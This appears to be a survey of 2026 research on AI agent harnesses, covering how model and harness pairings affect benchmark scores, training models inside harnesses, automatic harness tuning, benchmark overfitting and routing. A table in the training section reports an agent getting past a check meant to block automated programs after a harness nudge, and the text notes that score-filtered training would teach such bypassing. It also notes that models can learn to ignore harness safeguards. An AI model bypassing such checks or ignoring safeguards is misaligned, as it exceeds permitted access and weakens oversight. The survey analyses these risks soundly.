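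Hu and colleagues suggest that repairs follow a fairly fixed procedure that strong models can carry out without much support, and that developers may have trained them on. Rebuilding a program gives more chances to use extra tools, but only to models that can manage them. Hu and colleagues ran all ten models without extended reasoning, so the harness may have had more to do than in ordinary use.

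Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the agent loop. On GAIA's easier questions, the three loops were only 3 points apart with Claude Opus 4.7, excluding crashed attempts. On the harder questions, the prediction failed, as Opus had the largest gap between loops of the three Claude models, though the loops' different tools may have contributed to that gap.

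Li and colleagues found that a strong model's score depended heavily on the harness and a weaker model's barely changed. In *PolyWorkBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 out of 1 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex, a difference of 0.225, while GLM-5.1 stayed between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four harnesses. These figures are the best of up to three runs, although the paper labels them as scores for a single attempt. Taking the best of three attempts at each task separately shrinks Opus's range across harnesses to 0.141, so part of its gap came from tasks that it solved in some runs but not in others.

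One possible explanation for these results is that a harness helps most with tasks that a model can do only with support. The model would fail at tasks far beyond its ability and complete easy ones whichever harness it used. As models improve, the harness would make the most difference on harder tasks. This would explain why OpenCode's advantage faded on repairs but grew on whole programs, though no study has tested this explanation directly.

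Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, show how those two extremes can mislead. They ran four very small models, from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, in five harnesses on 18 tasks, and concluded that four sizes could not settle whether the harness effect grows or shrinks as models get larger. One harness was too hard for any of the models to use, which made the effect appear to grow with size. In the better harnesses, the largest model reached the maximum score on many tasks, which made the effect appear to shrink.

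With models this small, whether a run produced anything often depended on the harness. mini-SWE-agent produced none of the required files in 69% of runs, compared with 6% for Mingbird, which Wang and Huang built for small models. Turning off Mingbird's completion checks made no clear difference to the average score at any model size, although they had expected the checks to explain its advantage. Removing a rule that blocks repeated calls lowered the smallest model's score by 0.41 out of 1.

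### Why a pair works well or badly

The causes of the scores are less certain than the scores themselves. Reading a failed run can show where it went wrong, but the only way to tell whether that part of the harness mattered is to change it and run the task again.

**Tool-call habits** have the best support. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Kimi K3 attempted 282 tasks in OpenHands, which ended 48 of the runs (17%) after Kimi repeatedly sent edit requests without the required text. If those 48 tasks were of typical difficulty, the lost runs would account for a little over half of Kimi's deficit in OpenHands compared with openJiuwen. The researchers did not test this by giving OpenHands a different editor. Wang and colleagues did test a change to a tool interface. They removed the search layer in front of Hermes' browser tools, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B then completed more tasks.

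Qwen3.8-27B scored 39 points lower in Goose than in OpenCode on *Harness-Bench*, probably more because it stopped early than because it asked for tools that Goose does not have. It asked for missing tools on only 33 of the 261 tasks that the researchers inspected. Even if it would otherwise have earned full marks on all 33, this would explain no more than a third of the gap. Half of Qwen's runs in Goose ended within five requests, compared with a median of 10 to 18 in the other harnesses.

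GPT-6 Astra set its own timeouts, which explains why Pi's lack of a default time limit hurt it less than other models, but not why it did better in Pi than in harnesses that have such a limit. *Finding the Right Fit* attributes this to how little support Pi provides. Consistent with this, on Terminal-Bench 4 GPT made about 41 model calls per task in Pi and 189 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored 8 points lower. But the harnesses differ in many ways, and the researchers did not test any of the differences separately. They also give no specific reason for Claude's poor result in Pi, which contributed most to the reversal between the two models.

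**Tolerance of long instructions** is the most speculative explanation. A weak model may lose track of a long system prompt and dozens of tool descriptions, which would fit the finding that only stronger models benefited from OpenCode on large tasks. But none of these studies varied instruction length while keeping the tools the same. Li and colleagues attribute GLM-5.1's steady scores to an ability to follow instructions in different harnesses, but they infer this from the scores. Training with a particular harness could produce the same pattern.

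Kimi K2.7's failure on ClawMark is hard to explain. Zhang and colleagues noticed that in Pi the model often reasoned about an action and then ended its reply without requesting it. This happened in 40.5% of attempts in Pi, 6.75% in Codex and none in OpenCode or Deep Agents, and Pi and Codex are also where the model scored low. But within those two harnesses, the affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so the missing requests cannot be the main reason for a gap of 58 points. Images are another possible cause, since ClawMark includes them and the newer Kimi K3 also had its worst multimodal result in Codex on *Harness-Bench*. Running the same tasks with text descriptions in place of the images would test this guess.

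## What happens when a model is trained inside a harness?

The comparisons so far left the model unchanged, but developers can also train a model inside a harness. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the outcomes, and training adjusts the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

### From a scored run to a changed model

The simpler method is to record runs, often from a stronger model, keep the successful ones and train a model to reproduce the responses in them. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a large Qwen model attempting 1,638 software repairs in Pi and kept the 504 runs that passed the tests.

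In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model try each task several times and gives attempt $i$, with score $r_i$, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that task. Training makes the responses in a run more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the advantages are zero and the scores teach the model nothing.

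The responses include the tool calls. A successful repair in Codex contains patches in Codex's format, so training reinforces that format, along with the reasoning the model used to find the bug and the way it ended the run. Some developers also train the format directly. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes extra penalties for invalid tool names and malformed arguments in failed runs. The reason, according to *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, is that a model that cannot produce valid tool calls cannot work as a coding agent, whatever its other abilities.

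### Training through an unmodified harness

Reinforcement learning used to require developers to rebuild the agent loop inside the training software. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a newer approach in which the harness that users will run also runs the loop during training. Polar does this with a proxy, a program between the harness and the model. The harness sends requests as it would to its usual provider. The proxy translates them, passes them to the model in training, records the exact tokens of each response and returns the response in the format the harness expects. Polar then masks all text the model did not write, so the model is trained only on its own responses.

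Xu and colleagues trained a separate copy of the small model Qwen3.5-4B in each of four harnesses, using 293 repair tasks, and tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it was trained in.

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

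The untrained model solved a third of the tasks in Pi and almost none in Codex, so most of its failures in Codex came from trouble using the harness. Xu and colleagues suspect that Codex's unfamiliar tool formats caused this trouble. Training cut the gap between the best and worst harness from 31 points to 14. The gain in Qwen Code, the native harness for Qwen models, was three tasks out of 500 and could easily be chance. Each trained version was tested only in the harness it was trained in, so the results cannot show how much of a gain would carry over to another harness.

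### What a tuned model loses elsewhere

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested models that other developers had tuned on recorded runs. The models from Nebius and SWE-Lego were tuned on runs in OpenHands, and Nex-N1 on runs in several formats. The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untuned | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
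| Nebius, tuned from it | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, untuned | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, tuned from it | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Nex-N1, tuned from it | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |

Nebius's model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego's fell by 44 points in OpenCode, which could not parse its tool calls. In every other case, the tuned models still beat the untuned ones. Tuning raised the Nebius model's score by 24.5 points in OpenHands but by only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent.

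Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that tuning causes the divergence, because the untuned models' scores are closer together. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Untuned Qwen3-32B scored 72% lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, a larger relative drop than the 59% for Nebius's model, so mini-SWE-agent was probably just harder for models of this size. The researchers also took all the OpenHands scores except untuned Qwen3-32B's from earlier reports, and measured the rest of the table themselves.

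Tuning a model for a harness can also make it perform worse without one. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested models on writing single functions for a Python project. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 52.9 when asked directly and 0 in SWE-agent with a limit of ten steps. A model of the same size tuned for SWE-agent scored 5.9 when asked directly and 24.5 in the harness.

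### When the tools change after training

In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) changed the tools but kept the tasks the same. Their agents did chores in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The minimal harness described each tool in one line. A middle version also listed the tools that would work at each moment, and the richest version added full descriptions and named the object the agent was carrying.

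The agents trained with 13 tools. For the test, Kim and colleagues renamed the tools and merged them into five, so that the first call below became the second:

```
Go(receptacle="drawer 1")
ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")
```

Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO in the minimal harness, completed 2.7% of the tasks with the new tools, compared with 13.5% for the same model without any training. Renaming the tools without merging them hurt performance much less.

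With a second training algorithm, 81% of the calls from the model trained in the minimal harness were invalid. It made up names such as `GoToLocation`, which resembled the old tool's name but was not on the new list. The model trained in the richest harness made valid calls 96% of the time, and its success rate fell only from 86.9% to 69.6%. In the middle version, the list of usable tools by itself still left 75% of calls invalid. Perhaps the model learned from full descriptions to read about a tool before using it, but Kim and colleagues did not test that explanation.

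Models that trained in the minimal harness and got the richer one only afterward made up little of the difference. With GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B ended up more than 20 points behind versions that had trained with the richer harnesses from the start. These were small models in a simple world. The simulator also supplied the list of usable tools, which a real harness often could not do. A similar test on a simulated shopping site showed the same pattern.

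### Training across many harnesses

An obvious remedy is to vary the harness during training. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided a harness into five parts: the system prompt, the tool interface, the feedback, context management and the workflow. Three versions of each part give $3^5 = 243$ possible harnesses. They trained on 18 of these, chosen so that every pair of versions from two different parts appeared together exactly twice.

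One study compared training in 18 harnesses with training in a single harness, using two Qwen models and two algorithms. In Claude Code, which no model had seen in training, the models trained in 18 harnesses scored 2.5 to 8.7 points higher on average over three benchmarks than those trained in one. This is the best evidence so far that training in a variety of harnesses helps models work in new ones, because the comparison changed only the harnesses used in training.

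In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), however, training Qwen3-8B on runs from four harnesses barely helped. The model gained less than a point in those four and nothing measurable in a fifth, while the average pass rates in the four training harnesses differed by 7 points. The study had no version trained in a single harness, so it cannot isolate the effect of variety. With such small gains in the familiar harnesses, there was also little improvement to transfer. The study reused a fixed set of attempts at 183 tasks, whereas Bai and colleagues collected new attempts as the model improved.

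*OpenForgeRL* (2026) found that training in one harness somewhat improved a model's performance in others. Training a Qwen model in ZeroClaw alone raised its score by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. Training in all three harnesses raised those scores by 9.5 and 20.3 points, but the model had then trained in both OpenClaw and Codex. *Harness-S* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model with help from related harnesses and found that the gains carried over to Claude Code and OpenClaw, although the model scored lower there than in its home harness.

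Training in a variety of harnesses has not made larger models independent of the harness either. Le and colleagues note that Kimi K3's developer varied the harness during training. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4 still ranged from 11 to 29 across four harnesses.

Production harnesses may be poorly suited to training. *MiMo-V2.6* argues that they add safeguards and instructions that the task score does not measure, so the model can learn to ignore them, and it becomes unclear which behaviour led to the score. Xiaomi therefore trained on many small harnesses with interchangeable parts.

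### When the harness took the decisive step

A run's score does not show whether the model or the harness was responsible for it. *Finding the Right Fit* proposes labelling each important step according to what started it.

| Who started the step | Example | What the step can teach |
|---|---|---|
| The model | In Pi, Kimi K3 found and fixed four failures in its own work on a payment system | How to repair an error; this is the clearest training signal |
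| The model, after a message from the harness | openJiuwen told GPT-6 Astra to continue, and it got past a check meant to block automated programs | Whatever the model chose, so someone has to judge whether the choice was right |
| The harness | OpenHands ended a run after Kimi repeated a faulty edit | Little about what the model would have done with a clearer error message |

Filtering recorded runs by score would keep the run in which GPT-6 Astra got past the check and discard the two in which it left that step to the user. A model trained on the filtered runs would learn to get past such checks without being asked.

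Polar's mask does not solve this problem, because it excludes the harness's message but keeps the response that the message prompted. Reinforcement learning with GRPO has a related weakness, because it gives every response in a run the same advantage. If a command hangs in Pi and the run scores zero, training also discourages the sensible steps before that command.

To address Kimi's faulty edits, the researchers suggest collecting sequences in which the model makes a bad call, receives an error and corrects the call. They did not train a model on labelled runs, so the benefit is untested.

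### Moving a harness's gains into the model

In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the harness's contributions into actions the model can learn. They first used an automatic process to build a specialised harness for each kind of task. They then ran the model to be trained, Qwen3.5-9B, in a minimal harness with only a command line, while a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed each response before it took effect.

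The reviewer had the specialised harness's rules and advice, but no answers. It either passed Qwen's response or replaced it with one that the minimal harness could carry out. For example, if Qwen tried to finish too early, the reviewer could substitute a command that checked the work, and Qwen would see the result. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen on the resulting runs, then removed the reviewer and the specialised harness. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, except for the app tasks, where it shows the percentage of three-task groups completed.

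| Kind of task | Untrained, minimal harness | Untrained, specialised harness | Trained, minimal harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0 | 39.0 | 44.0 |
| Simulated apps | 26.8 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Chemical synthesis | 12.0 | 38.0 | 30.0 |
| Average | 23.3 | 41.7 | 44.3 |

The trained models also used 27 to 87% fewer input tokens than the untrained model in the specialised harness. The 21-point gain over the untrained model is large, but the 2.6-point lead over the specialised harness could be chance, since each result comes from one run on at most 100 tasks or groups. These figures come from separate models, each trained on one kind of task. A single model trained on all three kinds averaged 35.8.

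Part of the gain might have come from learning from a stronger model, so Ye and colleagues tried other training data for the chemistry tasks. Training on GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs in the minimal harness left Qwen at 12%. Training on its runs in the specialised harness lowered the score to 3%, because Qwen kept calling tools it no longer had. Training on reviews without the specialised guidance gave 11%, and training on reviews by a model that knew the answers gave 15%. Harness-Zero reached 30%. The gain therefore depended on both the guidance and expressing it through tools the model would still have.

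The trained model still did worse on chemistry than the specialised harness, which supplied knowledge of reactions and a program for checking molecules. It learned procedures more easily, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it.

### What a model can absorb

McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, expects models to keep learning in training what the harness used to supply, and engineers to keep deleting those parts of the harness. He cites OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows through compaction, and an Anthropic employee's remark that the Claude Code team had deleted 80% of its system prompt.

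Harness-Zero supports the first half of the argument. Ye and colleagues identified 28 habits that the untrained model showed on certain tasks only in the specialised harness. The trained models showed these habits without that harness in 82% of cases on average. McAteer's own examples are weaker, because a model trained to summarise its history still needs a harness to store the summary and send it back. He also reports that keeping earlier reasoning and adding compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, so those parts of the harness still mattered for a recent model.

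Some parts of a harness cannot move into the weights. A model can learn not to delete files outside a project, but only something outside the model can stop it when it makes a mistake. McAteer accepts this, and writes that a model that absorbs its permissions "has dissolved permissions". The state of a run, such as today's version of a file or the remaining budget, does not exist when the model is trained. Training can teach a model how to query a company's database, but the connection and credentials have to come from outside. *The Answer to the Harness Question* (2026) adds to this list the user's aims and constraints, which a developer cannot train into a model shared by everyone.

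Even when a model learns in training to do what a part of the harness did, deleting that part's code is safer in a native harness than in a model-agnostic one. A model-agnostic harness should keep the part as long as any model it supports still benefits from it.

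## Can one harness handle many kinds of task?

A harness can work with many models and still suit only one kind of task. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) divides an agent into the model, general scaffolding and environment-specific scaffolding. An environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a website, a game or a folder of code. General scaffolding, such as a shell, a file system and history handling, is useful for almost any task. Environment-specific scaffolding might be a controller that restarts one game, a way of laying out observations from one family of puzzles, or a program that checks molecules. An agent can depend heavily on its harness even if the harness contains nothing environment-specific.

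### Adding parts for new kinds of work

Developers usually extend a harness to new kinds of task by configuring it. For example, a browser tool lets a coding agent use websites, a skill gives it a procedure for a particular kind of document, and a completion check enforces a rule that matters in one field.

Each addition also assumes something about the task. A check that looks for an answer file helps with questions that need a written answer, but it would interrupt an agent whose job is to update a calendar. A browser tool's description takes up space in the model's context even when the task doesn't involve the web.

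An addition to a harness can also help one model and not another. Ye and colleagues tested two strong models in the specialised harnesses they had built for each kind of task. On the chemistry tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 31% to 56% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 50% to 66%. On the simulated apps, DeepSeek's score rose from 75.0% to 91.1%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 96.4% to 94.6%. That fall amounts to one group of tasks out of 56, so it could be chance. Either way, a model that already completes nearly every task has little to gain from extra instructions.

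### One agent in three environments

Rodionov tested whether a general agent could improve without any environment-specific parts. The agent was Codex with a small controller, a program that tells Codex to go on if it stops early. Each environment supplied a written description of the task, accepted actions in a common format and returned the results as files. The agent's code, prompts and tools stayed the same in all three environments:

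- ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover.
- AGI Maze has labyrinths with hidden layouts, of which Rodionov used 106.
- Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks.

Two versions of the agent differed in one instruction. In the baseline version, Codex was to continue until it had completed the task. In the stop-and-report version, it was to continue while it was confident, and to stop and report any problem or ambiguity. The controller replied to these reports only with a reminder of the goal, a suggestion to reread the description if necessary, and an instruction to carry on.

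Scores in the two game environments depend on both how much the agent completed and how few actions it needed. On ARC-AGI-3, stop-and-report raised the average score in all four combinations of model and reasoning effort, by 1.4 to 7.3 points. On AGI Maze, it raised the score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points, and lowered it by 0.2 points in the eighth. Changes on Terminal-Bench ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points.

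Nothing clearly got worse, but each average comes from only two or three runs, so a small loss on Terminal-Bench is still possible. The AGI Maze result is the most useful, because Rodionov developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3 and did not look at AGI Maze scores when choosing it.

He then compared the general agent with one made for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent sorts observations by level and attempt, requires Codex to keep a written model of the game, and uses a script to restart lost games. It has no extra facts about the games. Another version added only the scripted restart to stop-and-report. The table shows the scores, with token use in brackets, in millions, weighted so that output counts most and cached input least.

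| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | With scripted restart | ARC-AGI-3 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

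Although the general agent's task description already included the rule for when to restart, moving that rule into code closed 34 to 60% of the gap between stop-and-report and the specialised agent. Having the rule in context was evidently not enough for the model to use it well.

Higher scores came with higher costs in every row, so some of the gain may come from more reasoning. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the scripted restart tripled the cost. But with GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort, stop-and-report raised the score by 6.5 points and the cost by only about 2%. Extra computation alone can hardly explain that gain.

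The specialised agent's lead over stop-and-report shrank from about 18 points with GPT-5.5 to 7 with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. Stronger models may need less task-specific support, but a score of 91 also leaves little room for a lead.

More preparation did not always help either. In another test, the agent first worked through seven practice labyrinths with open maps. This lowered GPT-5.5's score on the real labyrinth by 2 to 9 points in all four comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 2 points at extra high effort and had mixed results at maximum effort.

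### Filing records in coding harnesses

*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested harnesses on a kind of office work, sorting records into folders and subfolders. Each of the 150 tasks gives the agent 36 to 60 short records from meeting summaries, issue threads or design proposals. A program compares the result with the original hierarchy, ignoring folder names. Nine models ran in Codex, DeepSeek Harness, Pi, Deep Agents and a plain ReAct loop with five tools for handling the records.

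The models' average scores spanned 27 points out of 100, while the average effect of each harness was between −0.7 and +0.6 points. When Ou and colleagues ran one model-harness pair three times, the pair's average score changed by up to 0.4 points, so most of the harness effects are close to the size of chance variation. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest in all five harnesses.

Harnesses made for coding can thus do this other work about as well as a plain loop. But the tasks need little beyond reading and moving files, which all five harnesses support, so they can't show whether a specialised tool would help. The harnesses also differed more on some tasks than they did on average. On the meeting notes, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 77.8 in DeepSeek Harness and 70.3 in Codex.

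*How good is your harness?* reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, by contrast, choosing the best harness improved results about as much as choosing the best model. Tuning for that benchmark is again a likely reason.

### Improving a harness automatically

Developers used to do this tuning by hand, but a model can now read the failed runs and change the code. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, start with a program that can call a model and a set of tools but has no strategy, not even an agent loop. They divide each benchmark into 200 training tasks, 50 validation tasks and 50 test tasks.

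1. The current harness runs on training tasks until it has collected a set number of failures.
2. A trace of each failed run records the functions, model calls and tool calls involved.
3. A separate model reads the traces and proposes new code. It may change only the main function and functions that took part in the failures, and add a few new ones. It may not write in task names or answers.
4. The new harness runs the failed tasks again. Solved tasks leave the set, and new failures take their place.
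5. At intervals, the harness runs on the validation tasks. If it solves fewer than the last accepted version did, the system undoes every change since that version.
6. When training ends, the final harness runs on the 50 unseen tasks.

They compared the result with an ordinary tool-calling loop on two benchmarks. BrowseComp-Plus has questions that require searching a fixed collection of documents, and WebArena-Verified is a corrected version of WebArena. The costs are for one run of all 50 test tasks.

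| Benchmark | Model | Tool-calling loop | Grown harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-OSS-120B | 40.0% ($6.70) | 49.3% ($0.87) |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 40.0% ($2.03) | 39.3% ($0.52) |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 12.0% ($8.33) | 29.3% ($0.81) |
| WebArena-Verified | GPT-OSS-120B | 30.0% ($2.72) | 45.3% ($0.10) |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 12.7% ($0.39) | 44.7% ($0.03) |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 6.7% ($7.26) | 45.3% ($0.10) |

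The margin of error on the grown harness's success rates is 12 to 13 points, so the 9-point gain for GPT-OSS-120B on BrowseComp-Plus could be due to chance. The two smaller models' gains on WebArena-Verified are far larger than the margin of error.

The savings come from replacing model calls with code. On WebArena-Verified, the grown harness called the model about 2 to 5 times per task, while the tool-calling loop called it 22 to 38 times. The grown harness's success rate was nearly the same with all three models, which suggests that success depended mostly on the code. That code has special handlers for the benchmark's shopping, forum and map tasks. The final test shows that these handlers work on new tasks from the same benchmark, but not that they would work on other websites. The costs exclude training, so the method is worthwhile only if the same kind of task comes up often.

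The validation step seems important. In a shorter experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, the full method solved 36% of the final tasks and a version without validation solved 22%. Without the validation step, success on the validation tasks rose to 30% and then fell to 16%, because later repairs damaged what earlier ones had achieved. Each version had only one training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

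### Searching over harness code

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave the search more freedom by letting Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, rewrite the entire harness in each round. Claude Code had the code, scores and traces of every earlier version on disk, and in the most demanding setting it read a median of 82 files per round. A typical search tested about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

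Access to the traces made the biggest difference. On text classification, the median harness it proposed reached 50.0% accuracy when it could read the traces, 34.9% when it had scores and summaries, and 34.6% when it had only scores.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search started from two strong harnesses, including Terminus-KIRA, which scored 74.7% with Claude Opus 4.6. The best harness it found scored 76.4%, a gain of one or two tasks out of 89. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the search reached 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the best earlier entry. In March 2026, these results ranked second among agents using Opus 4.6 and first among those using Haiku 4.5.

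Newer models have passed both scores without a tuned harness. Rodionov's general agent scored 84 to 87% with GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same benchmark. The versions are not strictly comparable, but a better model evidently raised the score more than the search had.

### Transfer to other models and tasks

Lee and colleagues found that a harness chosen using one model can also help others. They searched for a harness that retrieves solved examples for olympiad mathematics, chose the best one using GPT-OSS-20B, and then ran it with four other models. It improved accuracy with all five, by an average of 4.7 points over no retrieval. It beat ordinary keyword search by only 1.3 points, so most of the benefit came from having retrieval at all.

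A harness for text classification averaged 73.1% accuracy on nine datasets it had not been tuned on, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-designed method. It had the highest or joint highest accuracy on six of the nine.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, repeated this kind of search with GPT-OSS-20B and found a weaker result. They measured pass@$k$, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ succeed, the estimate for that task is

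$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The measure distinguishes how reliably an agent solves tasks from how many different tasks it can solve. An agent that always solves the same 50 of 100 tasks scores 50% however many attempts it gets. An agent with a 40% chance of solving any task on each attempt scores 40% with one attempt and about 92% with five.

With a single attempt, the tuned harness had a small advantage on two of three new datasets. With 64 attempts, it scored 6, 8 and 11 points below a simple prompt with labelled examples. The likely reason is a rule in the harness's code, developed during the search, that chose a prompt by the number and length of the possible labels. One prompt allowed several labels at once, which suits court cases with several criminal charges. The rule also selected that prompt for banking questions that each have exactly one correct label, so the model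 sometimes gave two labels and got the answer wrong.

Even on familiar kinds of task, much of the gain came from greater reliability. On the court cases, tuning raised single-attempt accuracy by 25 points, and 21 of those points came from cases the original harness already solved in some attempts.

Tuning the harness did extend what the model could do on some lookup tasks. For a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the right passage in 128 attempts. The tuned harness searched for the name it had just found and answered correctly 122 times. A rule to search for newly found names could help with many questions, unlike the rule about label lengths.

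### Fitting a harness to a benchmark

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to measure how much of a tuned harness's gain is overfitting, meaning that it depends on peculiarities of the benchmark. Suppose the original harness $H_0$ scores $S(H_0)$ and the tuned harness $\hat H$ scores $S(\hat H)$ on the tasks used for tuning. Ding and colleagues build two more harnesses for comparison. $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the original with as much computation as the tuned one uses, for example through repeated attempts and a vote. $\hat H^{\text{neutral}}$ is the tuned harness without the shortcuts they found in its code. The gain then has three parts:

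$$O = S(\hat H) - S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})$$
$$T = S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0)$$
$$G = S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})$$

$O$ is the gain from overfitting, $T$ the gain from extra computation and $G$ the remaining gain, which may carry over to other tasks. In the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, $O$ accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and $T$ for 14%.

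The remaining third is an upper limit, because any shortcuts that Ding and colleagues missed count towards $G$. They found no shortcuts with two Qwen models on SWE-bench and attributed the whole gain to $G$, but those tuned harnesses scored lower than the original on unseen tasks.

In the most extreme case, a harness for ALFWorld, the simulated household, grew from 66 to 503 lines of code and completed every task in the search set without calling the model. It had a table of likely places for 47 kinds of object, and fixed recipes such as using the fridge to cool things.

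Unseen tasks from the same benchmark may not expose a shortcut based on how the whole benchmark works. *Bad Genius* (2026) points out that such a shortcut can still work on unseen tasks because they work the same way, whereas a shortcut tied to one task fails on others. It therefore recommends changing the test conditions as well as the tasks.

Several studies have nevertheless found overfitting even when only the tasks were new. *EMHO* (2026), which tuned harnesses for navigation and for handling objects, reports that in several runs the score on the tasks used for tuning held steady or kept rising while the score on unseen tasks levelled off or fell. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tuned agents on some Terminal-Bench tasks and later introduced others. One method, GEPA, greatly improved scores on the first set, but its changes helped little or lowered scores on the second.

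A tuned harness should also beat repeated attempts with the starting harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, allowing five rounds for each. When neither could use the benchmark's tests, the tuned harnesses averaged 67.4% across three models, slightly below the starting harness's 68.2%. The starting harness reached 72.3% when the model made five attempts and chose the best.

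Long games were an exception. On ARC-AGI-3, revising the harness for each game led to a score 80% higher, in relative terms, than refining attempts with a fixed harness. This is consistent with Rodionov's finding that game-specific control helps there, but a harness revised for a single game is about as specialised as possible.

A search for a general-purpose harness needs varied tasks from the start. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws every training batch from five benchmarks in different fields, so that each change has to work for all of them, and then tests the harness on five others. A developer who adds parts by hand can do something similar by keeping a few tasks of each kind and rerunning them all after every change.

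### One shared harness or several with a router

The alternative is to keep several specialised harnesses and choose one for each task. Ye and colleagues point out that a shared harness loses some of the gains from specialisation, while a collection needs routing and repeatedly uses extra context, model calls and tool calls. Someone also has to maintain every harness and retest it when the model changes.

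Routers differ in what they use to choose:

- *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026) has a base harness and several specialists, each of which fixes a particular kind of failure. A model reads the task description and picks a specialist only if it clearly fits. If the model's confidence is below 0.7, the task stays with the base harness. Another version of the router also looks at a run of the base harness, which gives it more evidence but means paying for that run first.
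- *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations* (2026) looks up the harness in a table of task classes, which takes no extra model call once the class is known. If the agent's check of its own work fails, the system tries again with a harness that offers more information and tools.
- *HM-ROUTER* (2026) chooses the model and the harness together, so it has to estimate scores for pairs that nobody has tested.

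A wrong choice can cost more than a right one gains. Suppose that a general harness solves 60% of all tasks, and that a specialist solves 75% of the tasks it was made for and 40% of the rest. If 30% of tasks suit the specialist and the router classifies a share $a$ of each kind correctly, the change in the overall success rate, in points, is

$$0.3 \times 15a - 0.7 \times 20\,(1-a) = 18.5a - 14$$

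In this invented example, routing helps only if the router is right more than about 76% of the time. At 90% accuracy the gain is 2.7 points, not counting the router's overhead. *Object-Oriented Harness* stays with the general harness in doubtful cases, which is sensible because it risks missing a 15-point gain rather than taking a 20-point loss.

For most teams, a general harness with files, a shell and good history handling is the better starting point. A specialist harness is worth adding for work that recurs often, if its gain carries over to unseen tasks. A team that can train its own model can try to move the specialist's gains into the weights, as Ye and colleagues did, and so avoid routing tasks between harnesses.
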